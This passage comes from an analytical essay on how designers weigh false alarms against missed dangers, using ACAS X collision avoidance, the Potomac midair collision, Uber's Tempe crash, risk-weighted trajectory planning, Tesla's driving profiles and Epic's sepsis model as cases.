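A near collision traditionally means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The negative cost is a small reward for not alerting, which encourages the system to end an alert once the danger has passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos write that they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", though they deliberately set the cost of an alert low compared with that of a near collision. They gave strengthening an alert a lower cost than reversing one because strengthening requires a less severe manoeuvre.

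A method called dynamic programming turns the model and the costs into a table of advisories. It starts at the moment of closest approach, when the aircraft have either come too close or not, and works backwards one second at a time. For every state *s*, it calculates

J_k(*s*) = min over *a* of [C(*s*, *a*) + Σ T(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × J_(k−1)(*s*′)].

Here *a* is a possible action, such as "climb" or no alert, and C is its immediate cost. T is the probability that the encounter will be in state *s*′ one second later, and the sum covers every such state. J_k is the lowest expected cost with *k* seconds left. The best action achieves this minimum. If we treat costs as negative utilities, minimising expected cost is the same as maximising expected utility.

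The calculation took less than a minute on one processor core. In flight, the system estimates the current state every second and looks up the cost of each action. Because the sensors are imperfect, it averages these costs over the states the aircraft might be in. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for "descend", 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for "climb", so the system issued a "descend" alert.

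### What doubling the alert cost does

Suppose the system can alert now or never. If the chance of a near collision is *p*₀ without an alert and *p*₁ with one, the expected costs are *p*₀ and 0.01 + *p*₁. Alerting is better when *p*₀ − *p*₁ is greater than 0.01, or one percentage point. This is the earlier threshold rule, adjusted because an alert does not always prevent the collision. If the alert cost doubles to 0.02, the alert has to lower the probability by more than two percentage points. The table shows three invented encounters.

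| Chance without an alert | Chance with an alert | Reduction (percentage points) | Alert cost 0.01 | Alert cost 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4 | alert | alert |
| 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.2 | alert | no alert |
| 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.7 | no alert | no alert |

Doubling the alert cost from 0.01 to 0.02 changes only the second encounter. In a thousand encounters like it, pilots would receive 1,000 fewer alerts, but there would be 15 near collisions instead of three, or one more for about every 83 alerts avoided. That exchange is worthwhile at a cost of 0.02, which makes a near collision as bad as 50 alerts, but not at 0.01, which makes it as bad as 100.

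The real system can also wait. Suppose the second encounter becomes harmless a few seconds later in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth the chance of a near collision rises to 15% and a late alert can reduce it only to 4%. Alerting at once has an expected cost of 0.01 + 0.003 = 0.013. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.005, so the system waits. In a thousand such encounters, waiting avoids 900 alerts and causes one more near collision. A passenger who thought a near collision was more than 900 times as bad as an alert would want the system to alert at once.

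When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, ACAS X delays its advisory until it is clearer which will pass above the other. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

The system's caution also depends on its probability model. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos kept the costs fixed and varied how erratically aircraft fly in the model. With more erratic flight, the system alerted more often and allowed fewer near collisions. They also tested a version that evaluated each action using whichever of several models was least favourable to it. An engineer could therefore make the system more cautious without changing the costs, and someone who inspected only the cost table would not see the change.

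### Tuning the costs

Holland and colleagues describe how engineers started from the 2011 costs and revised the system nine times over fifteen months of tuning. Each time, they generated a new table and compared it with TCAS. To measure safety, they simulated millions of encounters using a model built from nine months of US radar data. To measure disruption, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually and used a flight simulator to check the timing of alerts.

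The first version reversed its commands nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds, and the aircraft still came too close. The engineers raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite. Early versions also alerted less often than TCAS but ordered more climbs and descents, so the engineers raised the general alert cost and added a cost that grew with the difference between the commanded and current vertical speeds.

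By the end of this process, the engineers were choosing costs largely to produce the behaviour they wanted. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had suggested that a designer could fix the required level of safety and choose the alert cost that gave the fewest alerts, or fix the maximum acceptable number of alerts and choose the cost that gave the most safety. In either case the important preference is the target, and the cost follows from it. To find out whose preferences ACAS X contains, one would need to ask who set the targets and who decided that the results were good enough.

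One of the engineers' requirements was that ACAS X do at least as well as the older system, TCAS, on every measure, so the compromises in TCAS became the minimum standard for its successor. The one small exception in the final results was that ACAS X strengthened its commands 6% more often than TCAS.

### Who had a say

Holland and colleagues grouped their measures under safety, operational suitability and pilot acceptability. Operational suitability is how much alerts disrupt pilots and air traffic control. Pilot acceptability covers alerts that pilots might distrust or find confusing, such as a command to climb towards an aircraft above them.

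Pilots and regulators had a large part in the work. All three researchers were pilots, including one with 22 years of flying in the US Air Force. The FAA paid for the programme, and *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*, an FAA planning document, acknowledges contributors from the agency, Lincoln Laboratory and several contractors. For flight tests, Kochenderfer and colleagues planned to record the pilots' reactions and comments. Slides from the FAA (2013) describe a related study in which pilots and controllers watched videos of encounters and judged whether turn commands would be acceptable. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, bodies in which industry and government work together, were to produce the technical standards.

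None of these documents describes consulting passengers or people on the ground. Passengers' interests entered through the safety measure, which counts near collisions. The 2011 cost table gave every near collision a cost of 1, whether the aircraft carried two people or six hundred, and whether they were over a city or the sea. The FAA represents the public in a general sense, but it also runs air traffic control, which the alerts disrupt.

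The final version of ACAS X did better than TCAS on both main measures, near collisions and alerts. For every 1,000 near collisions without any system, about 36 would happen with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. These totals include near collisions that the system itself causes by moving an aircraft into danger, about 16 with TCAS and eight with ACAS X. Holland and colleagues also report 59% fewer alerts in their summary, though one passage gives 50%. An earlier version, described by Kochenderfer and colleagues, had reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40%, but alerted 38% more often than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. All these results come from the developers' simulations, which are weaker evidence than a record of actual flights.

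### Does a shared interest make consultation unnecessary?

Pilots and passengers on both aircraft share the risk of dying in a collision, whereas a self-driving car can endanger pedestrians while its own passenger is safe. If the simulations are right, a passenger who cared only about collisions and a pilot who cared mainly about needless alerts would both choose ACAS X over TCAS.

They might still disagree about how to tune it. In a realistic simulation, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared alert costs of 0.01 and 0.1. With the lower cost, the new system alerted about as often as TCAS and allowed fewer near collisions. With the higher cost, it alerted much less often and still allowed fewer near collisions than TCAS, though more than with the lower cost. A passenger hardly notices most alerts and might have preferred the safer setting. Pilots and controllers have to deal with every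 alert, and it was their reactions that the engineers studied.

But a passenger would not want a system that alerted constantly. Mike Castle, an engineer who worked on ACAS X, told the Flight Safety Foundation that such a design could be perfectly safe, but that a system must also be suitable for operations. More than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal flying, and frequent alerts can make pilots less likely to obey them. Smith (2013) notes in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* that TCAS alerts so often near some parallel runways that pilots switch off its resolution advisories during the approach. An unnecessary manoeuvre can also bring an aircraft close to a third one.

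The alert cost therefore combines at least two things. One is danger to passengers that the model leaves out, such as the risk that pilots will ignore a later alert. Another is workload, delay and annoyance for pilots, controllers and airlines. Passengers have good reason to accept the first but might dispute the second, and the figure of 0.01 doesn't separate them. Research on how often pilots ignore or disable alerts could help separate the two.

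The shared interest also depends on the pilot being in the aircraft. Engineers are developing another version, ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft. A remote operator would lose only equipment in a collision, while people in the other aircraft could die, so there is much less reason to assume that the operator's tolerance for alerts would suit them.

### Alerts near the ground and the Potomac collision

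On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), identifies many failures, including the design of the helicopter routes, heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, blocked radio transmissions, weak safety management at both the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army, and gaps in the aircraft's alerting equipment.

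The jet's TCAS worked as designed. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wagner (2026) reports that the crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. Airlines instruct pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The crew never received a resolution advisory, because TCAS suppresses these below 900 feet during descent and below 1,100 feet during climb. Wagner describes these limits as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts.

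A limit like this encodes a much stronger preference than any cost in the 2011 table. Below the limit, TCAS would not issue a resolution advisory even if a collision were certain, so the alert cost there is in effect infinite.

Nuisance alerts are a problem near airports. Airport traffic patterns and approaches to parallel runways produced 27% of the TCAS alerts that Holland and colleagues analysed. At low altitude, an aircraft told to descend might also hit the ground. That risk would justify suppressing commands to descend, but it is a weaker reason to suppress commands to climb.

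ACAS X would not have solved this problem by itself, because the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, has the same altitude limits. In Wagner's simulations of the accident, ACAS Xa gave a traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS. According to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, told an NTSB hearing that neither system would have issued a resolution advisory. The engineers had replaced the rules for choosing an advisory and tuned the costs over many rounds, but the old altitude limits still overrode the result near the ground.

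When the NTSB's investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in simulation, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. Equipping the Army helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, reduced the risk by more than 50% without any change to the jet's limits. These figures are a strong reason to reconsider the limits, but they apply to the circumstances of one accident. A regulator would also need to know how many extra alerts a lower limit would cause during ordinary landings, and how often those alerts would make pilots abandon a safe approach. Wagner's presentation does not give those numbers.

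### Adoption since the accident

Regulators in the United States and Europe now permit airlines to use ACAS X. The FAA has approved standards for ACAS Xa, while ACAS Xr was still under development in January 2026. The NTSB has recommended moving both new and existing aircraft to ACAS X, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) by ALPA, the main US airline pilots' union.

Much of the political dispute has been about a different piece of equipment, ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and can show them to pilots. According to Hindustan Times' *This $50,000 Safety Fix Is Dividing the Aviation Industry and Washington*, it could cost $50,000 per aircraft, and the FAA's head told the NTSB that his agency would not require it unless Congress acted. The pilots' union supported a stricter Senate bill, while airlines and air traffic controllers supported the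 House's version.

In March 2026, the victims' families welcomed changes to the House bill but refused to endorse it without firm deadlines, as WSOC-TV's *Revised House aviation safety bill wins NTSB support* reported. They warned that delays in negotiation and rulemaking would lead to deaths. The families could speak for passengers in a way that nobody had during the tuning of ACAS X, but only because 67 people had died.

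*NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the NTSB was still urging Congress to reconcile the two bills in late July. In September the NTSB called the FAA's responses to 11 of the board's 33 recommendations unacceptable (AVweb, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*). The FAA had not yet indicated whether it would propose a rule requiring ADS-B In.

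## Self-driving cars: risks divided between passengers and other road users

Uber's engineers programmed an experimental self-driving car to wait a second before braking whenever it detected an emergency. They did this to limit false alarms, much as TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in aircraft, withholds its commands near the ground to limit nuisance alerts. Unlike pilots in a mid-air collision, the people inside a car are in little danger when it hits a pedestrian, so a setting that suits them can kill somebody outside it.

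### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software did in the seconds before the crash.

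The car was travelling at 44 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

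Several design choices then kept the car from braking hard. The software suppressed braking for one second, which gave it time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the system as alerting the operator during this second, but according to the NTSB the alert came only when the second was over. The software also limited deceleration to 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and limited the rate at which deceleration increased to 5 m/s³. If it could not avoid a collision within these limits, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. It reached that stage 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

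Uber told investigators that it added the one-second delay to stop false alarms from causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The figures do not show how many of those 25 followed needless braking. Fewer false alarms benefited Uber, the people in its cars and the drivers behind them, while pedestrians and cyclists bore most of the risk of braking too late. To work out Uber's error exchange rate, an outsider would also need to know how often false alarms occurred and how much harm they would have done.

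Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because the software would still not have braked hard for a collision it could not avoid. If Uber had dropped both rules but kept the limit of 5 m/s³, the car would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 22 mph. These estimates ignore brake lag and the extra time Herzberg would have had to get clear. This seemingly technical limit therefore mattered at least as much to her as the delay did.

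Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could have received conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

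Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. In the autumn of 2017 it had gone from two people per vehicle to one, which allowed it to run more test vehicles. The operator in Tempe was looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But a design that depends on constant human attention passes the risk of inattention to people outside the car, who cannot know whether anyone is watching the road.

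After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, kept Volvo's system switched on, and returned to two people per vehicle. It reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests Uber could have protected pedestrians better with little downside, but the evidence is limited because Uber had also improved its detection software and was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

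### A planner that divides risk explicitly

Uber's preferences were in a delay, two braking limits and a rule about unavoidable collisions. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) put most of theirs into one formula in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their software generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk each path creates for every road user nearby. It then chooses the path with the lowest score under the formula and repeats the process at the next time step.

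The risk to each person is the probability of a collision multiplied by its estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts how other road users will move, which gives the probability. The harm estimate depends mainly on how abruptly each party's speed would change:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a car of 1,920 kg hits a stationary pedestrian of 80 kg at 30 mph, the pedestrian's speed changes by 28.8 mph and the car's by 1.2 mph. A statistical model fitted to US crash records converts the change in speed, Δv, and the area of impact into the probability of a serious or worse injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and people on foot or on bicycles.

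The researchers left out age and gender, and chose not to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. As a result, the planner treats a path that will certainly cause a serious injury as nearly equal to one that will certainly cause a death, because both have a harm close to 1.

The cost of the risk on each path is then

w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M.

J_B is the average risk across all road users, so minimising it minimises total risk. J_E is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users, so it penalises unequal risks. J_M, which protects the worst off, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer on a given path, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. The three weights, w, determine how much each goal matters.

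As an invented example, suppose the car is about to pass a cyclist while another car approaches. Passing close carries a 1% chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.6, and puts nobody else at risk. Moving out keeps the cyclist safe but carries a 1.5% chance of a collision that causes a harm of 0.25 each to the car's own passenger and the other driver. The cyclist's risk from passing close is therefore 0.6%. Moving out gives the passenger and the other driver a risk of 0.375% each, or 0.75% in total. With γ set at 10, the costs in thousandths are as follows:

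| | Pass close | Move out |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk, J_B | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Inequality, J_E | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Worst possible harm, J_M | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The choice depends on the weights:

| Weights (total risk, equality, worst off) | Cost of passing close | Cost of moving out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | pass close |
| 4, 1, 0 | 12.0 | 12.5 | pass close |
| 2, 1, 0 | 8.0 | 7.5 | move out |
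| 4, 1, 1 | 18.0 | 12.5 | move out |
| 1, 1, 1 | 12.0 | 5.0 | move out |

If the designer cares only about total risk, the cyclist bears all of it. Without the term for the worst off, the car moves out only if equality gets more than a third as much weight as total risk.

The power γ matters just as much. Raising it from 10 to 20 reduces the worst-harm cost of passing close from 6.0 to about 0.04. With the weights unchanged at 4, 1 and 1, the car then passes close to the cyclist instead of moving out. Someone who inspected only the weights would still conclude that the designer had given real priority to the worst off.

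Geisslinger and colleagues also give a person's risk less weight in the total if that person is responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Suppose the cyclist should not have been on that road, so the planner counts only half of the cyclist's risk. The average risk of passing close falls from 2.0 to 1.0. With weights of 2, 1 and 0, the weighted sum for passing close falls from 8.0 to 6.0, and the car again passes close. Such a planner would have discounted the danger to Herzberg because she was crossing where she should not have been. The researchers assign motor vehicles a small share of responsibility for their mass alone, and never discount anyone's risk completely. They acknowledge that the software may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

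When a sufficiently safe path is available, the planner also adds costs for delay and discomfort to the cost of risk. The car could wait behind the cyclist, which would put nobody at risk but would delay its passenger. With equal weights, moving out has a risk cost of 5.0, so the car would wait only if the cost of the delay were lower. Moving out saves the passenger time, but the other driver bears half of the risk. To limit such trades, the planner has a maximum acceptable risk and considers paths above it only when no others are available. A maximum of 0.5% would rule out passing close, whatever the weights.

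The researchers tested the planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks than with the selfish planner, while the car's own risk was similar. In the accidents that occurred in the simulation, however, harm to other road users was similar under the equal-weights and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The other road users in the simulation did not react to the car, and the test left out responsibility. The planner has been shown to redistribute estimated risk, but not yet to prevent injuries.

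### A setting for the passenger

Geisslinger and colleagues did not recommend particular weights. They wrote that the weights should be based on a social consensus among all road users, but also that users should have some choice, and that they would next study users' preferences. The consensus can conflict with what users choose. In earlier surveys, many people approved of cars that save the most lives but would rather buy one that protects its occupants. If "users" means buyers, the study will leave out many of the people the car might hit.

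Paté-Cornell imagines a dashboard knob that would let passengers set the car's level of risk aversion. A 2017 paper by Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor discusses a similar "ethical knob" for customising automated vehicles. Paté-Cornell sees a liability problem if a car has an accident while its knob is set to a high tolerance for risk. The passenger chose the setting, but the manufacturer offered it, and an injured pedestrian would need access to the car's records to prove what the setting was.

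She justifies the knob by arguing that passengers in an autonomous vehicle take on its inherent risk. This argument works for some failures, such as a 2023 incident she mentions in which a vehicle nearly drove into a trench, but it does not work for pedestrians. A passenger who turned the knob to "very cautious" might even get the selfish planner from the simulations, which protects its occupants by accepting more risk for everyone else, including pedestrians.

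Gogoll and Müller (2017) argue that an outside institution should impose a setting that minimises total harm, rather than let owners choose their own. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, illustrate the argument with four owners. Each programs a car either to hit a wall, which endangers its driver, or to carry on towards five pedestrians. If all four choose the wall, each receives 16 points. If all four choose the pedestrians, each receives 8. An owner who is the only one to choose the wall receives 4, while the others receive 12. Each owner does better by protecting themselves, whatever the others do, so they all end up with 8 instead of 16. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which a mandatory setting would solve.

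On this argument, even selfish owners might welcome a rule if they are sometimes pedestrians. But the five pedestrians in the illustration receive no points. Someone who walks everywhere never gains from a car that protects its occupants, so they have reason to want the mandatory setting whether or not it benefits owners. They would also have reason to object if owners agreed among themselves on a setting that protected pedestrians less.

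### What surveys can tell a designer

De Melo and colleagues tested whether people would protect themselves in this way. In four online experiments, they asked US participants to program a car to either swerve into a wall or continue towards five pedestrians. Most earlier studies had assumed that whoever the car hit would certainly die, but these experiments varied the chance of serious injury or death.

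In the first experiment, with 94 participants, the driver and the pedestrians faced the same risk, which ranged from 10% to 90%. People were somewhat less willing to swerve as the risk rose. A fixed weighting of their own safety against other people's can't explain this, because raising both risks equally leaves the comparison unchanged. A planner that minimised a weighted sum of risks would therefore fail to reproduce their choices, even with weights taken from the same people.

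The second experiment, with 276 participants, varied the two risks separately. People swerved more often when the pedestrians' risk was higher and less often when their own risk was higher. In the third, 111 participants could specify how high the pedestrians' risk had to be before the car should swerve. On average this threshold rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it. With five pedestrians and one driver, swerving minimizes expected injuries whenever each pedestrian's risk is more than a fifth of the driver's.

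The average thresholds are hard to turn into a setting for a car. The researchers recorded a threshold of 0 for participants who always chose the wall and 100 for those who always chose the pedestrians. An average of 40 could mean that most people wanted something near 40, or that six in ten always chose the wall and four in ten always chose the pedestrians, in which case a car set at 40 would suit nobody.

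In the fourth experiment, the researchers told 200 participants how people had supposedly chosen before. Some heard that between 55% and 85% had chosen the wall, depending on the pedestrians' risk, and others heard that between 5% and 35% had. The first group chose the wall more often, but many participants in the second group also chose it, contrary to Gogoll and Müller's prediction that owners would always protect themselves. De Melo and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should consider giving owners some control, within limits that they and governments set.

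The experiments only weakly support that conclusion. Participants were in no danger, so they lost nothing by choosing to sacrifice themselves in a simulation. They all took the role of the car's owner, and the researchers suggest that people asked to imagine being the pedestrian might answer differently. The fourth experiment is also a reason for caution about surveys in general. If people's answers depend on what they believe others have chosen, a company or a campaign could change the "public preference" by publicising a particular result.

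Designers may also have good reasons to disregard a clear majority. Research cited by De Melo and colleagues, including the 2018 Moral Machine study of choices in hypothetical dilemmas, suggests that the ages of the people involved may affect preferences. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude age from their planner, as ethics committees require. Designers can learn from a survey what people would choose, but not whether they are entitled to impose that choice on someone it disadvantages.

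### Who sets the standard in law

When Herzberg died, the law left nearly all of these choices to Uber. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, had no mandatory standards for automated driving systems. It invited developers to publish their own safety assessments, which were voluntary and did not need its approval. Arizona's governor had issued new rules 17 days before the crash. They required test vehicles with a person inside to comply with existing federal and state law, but set no other safety requirements for them. Companies testing vehicles with nobody inside had to submit a written statement, but the state had no process for verifying it. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death.

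European and international bodies have set out principles, several of which Geisslinger and colleagues used in their planner. Germany's ethics code for automated driving supports balancing risks between road users. An expert group appointed by the European Commission wants pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users. A United Nations framework document requires that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". None of these principles supplies the weights or the maximum acceptable risk that a planner needs. The term "non-tolerable" also does not specify to whom the risk must be tolerable. Whoever turns the principles into numbers, whether a manufacturer or a regulator, still makes most of the decision. These documents therefore do not settle Thoma's question of whether a car should act for its user or its regulator.

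Speed limits are an exception, because they are public and numerical and apply to everyone. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a speed limit in a town already implies a judgement about how much risk is acceptable in exchange for faster traffic. Public authorities make that judgement on behalf of pedestrians as well as drivers.

### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla gave its customers a setting that may override this judgement. Its Full Self-Driving system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises, and the driver can choose how assertively it drives. In October 2025 Tesla introduced a profile called Mad Max, which has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than a profile called Hurry, according to a release note reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*.

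Some drivers reported on social media that Teslas in "Mad Max" mode could exceed speed limits, and NHTSA asked Tesla for information. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), the agency said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic laws. This answers Paté-Cornell's question about liability, at least while a human is supervising, but it does little to protect people near the car. The driver who selects Mad Max gets home sooner, but if the car hits a pedestrian at 40 mph instead of 30, the pedestrian's change in speed is 9.6 mph greater, while the car's is 0.4 mph greater. Drivers have some reason for restraint because they could also be hurt in a crash with a lorry or a wall, but they have much less reason to consider people on foot.

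It is not known whether Mad Max has made the roads more dangerous. NHTSA was already investigating Full Self-Driving for other reasons, in an inquiry opened on 7 October 2025 that covers about 2.88 million vehicles, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It had 58 reports of violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Its letter to Tesla that December, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), lists running red lights, driving on the wrong side of the road and using lanes improperly. The alleged defect does not include speeding or the driving profiles.

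In its letter, NHTSA asks for more than 30 details about each incident, including the software version and the car's speed when it first alerted the driver. The list does not include the driver's chosen profile, although the vehicle logs that NHTSA also requested may include it. Nobody can compare profiles without this information, and a fair comparison would also have to account for which drivers choose Mad Max and which roads they use it on.

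Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. The company asked for more time that month and again on 19 February, the day before its new deadline (Electrek, 2026). In March, NHTSA (2026) gave it until 13 April to submit part of the response. Outsiders may learn little from the answers. In a separate NHTSA investigation into how Full Self-Driving performs in glare, fog and dust, nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

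Tesla now also operates robotaxis, whose passengers do not drive. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that these cars exceed speed limits in active school zones. The agency's summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and records no crashes or injuries. In October NHTSA began to evaluate the petition, which it may still deny. If the allegation is true, NHTSA cannot blame a human driver, because Tesla chose the speed that put children crossing the road at risk.

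## Hospital alarms and triage: missed cases against false alarms

A hospital patient can suffer from both missed cases and false alarms, whereas a pedestrian gains almost nothing when a car raises fewer false alarms. If an alarm misses sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, the patient may die. A false alarm may lead to unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics. Because each patient faces both risks, patients could sensibly say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case. But software companies and hospitals set the alarm threshold, and nurses and doctors answer the alarms.

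Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model scores each adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

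### The Michigan study and Epic's reply

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6 and checked which patients developed sepsis.

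| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Its AUROC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later found a similar average, 0.65, across several hospital systems. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

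Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, and only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The model raised about seven false alarms for every patient with sepsis it flagged, but 33 for each of the 183 whose treatment an alert might have improved.

Epic cited the same 183 patients in its defence, as people doctors might otherwise have missed. Its spokesperson told TechTarget that the study had left out the tuning hospitals need to do first, and had used a threshold that "casts a wide net". The second objection is about the error exchange rate, but the study's threshold of 6 was within the vendor's recommended range of 5 to 8, according to PcMED Project's *How Does a New Sepsis Prediction Model Compare*. The model already missed 67% of cases at that threshold, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms only by missing more. The main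 problem was that the model ranked patients poorly, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

The two sides also disagreed about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it may partly have been detecting what doctors already suspected. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

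Andrew Wong, the first author of the Michigan study, also led a test of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 and did better than the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each site at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

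| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% |

The same score therefore means different things in different hospitals. A threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan but more than 60% at Emory.

These figures leave out some of the patients with the most to lose. The researchers identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom both the doctors and the software missed was not counted as a missed case. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable then. This exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

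Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at nine hospitals in Massachusetts without showing the scores to staff. They compared three standard definitions of sepsis. Of the same 198,494 visits, 2,366 counted as sepsis under one definition and 5,832 under another. Whoever chooses the definition decides which patients can count as missed, much as the pathologists who read the dioxin slides decided which rats counted as having cancer.

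### From an alert threshold to an exchange rate

The threshold formula given earlier requires a probability, and Epic's score is not one. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. One of the thresholds they examined was a score of 9, and treating it as a 9% risk would give a meaningless exchange rate of about ten to one.

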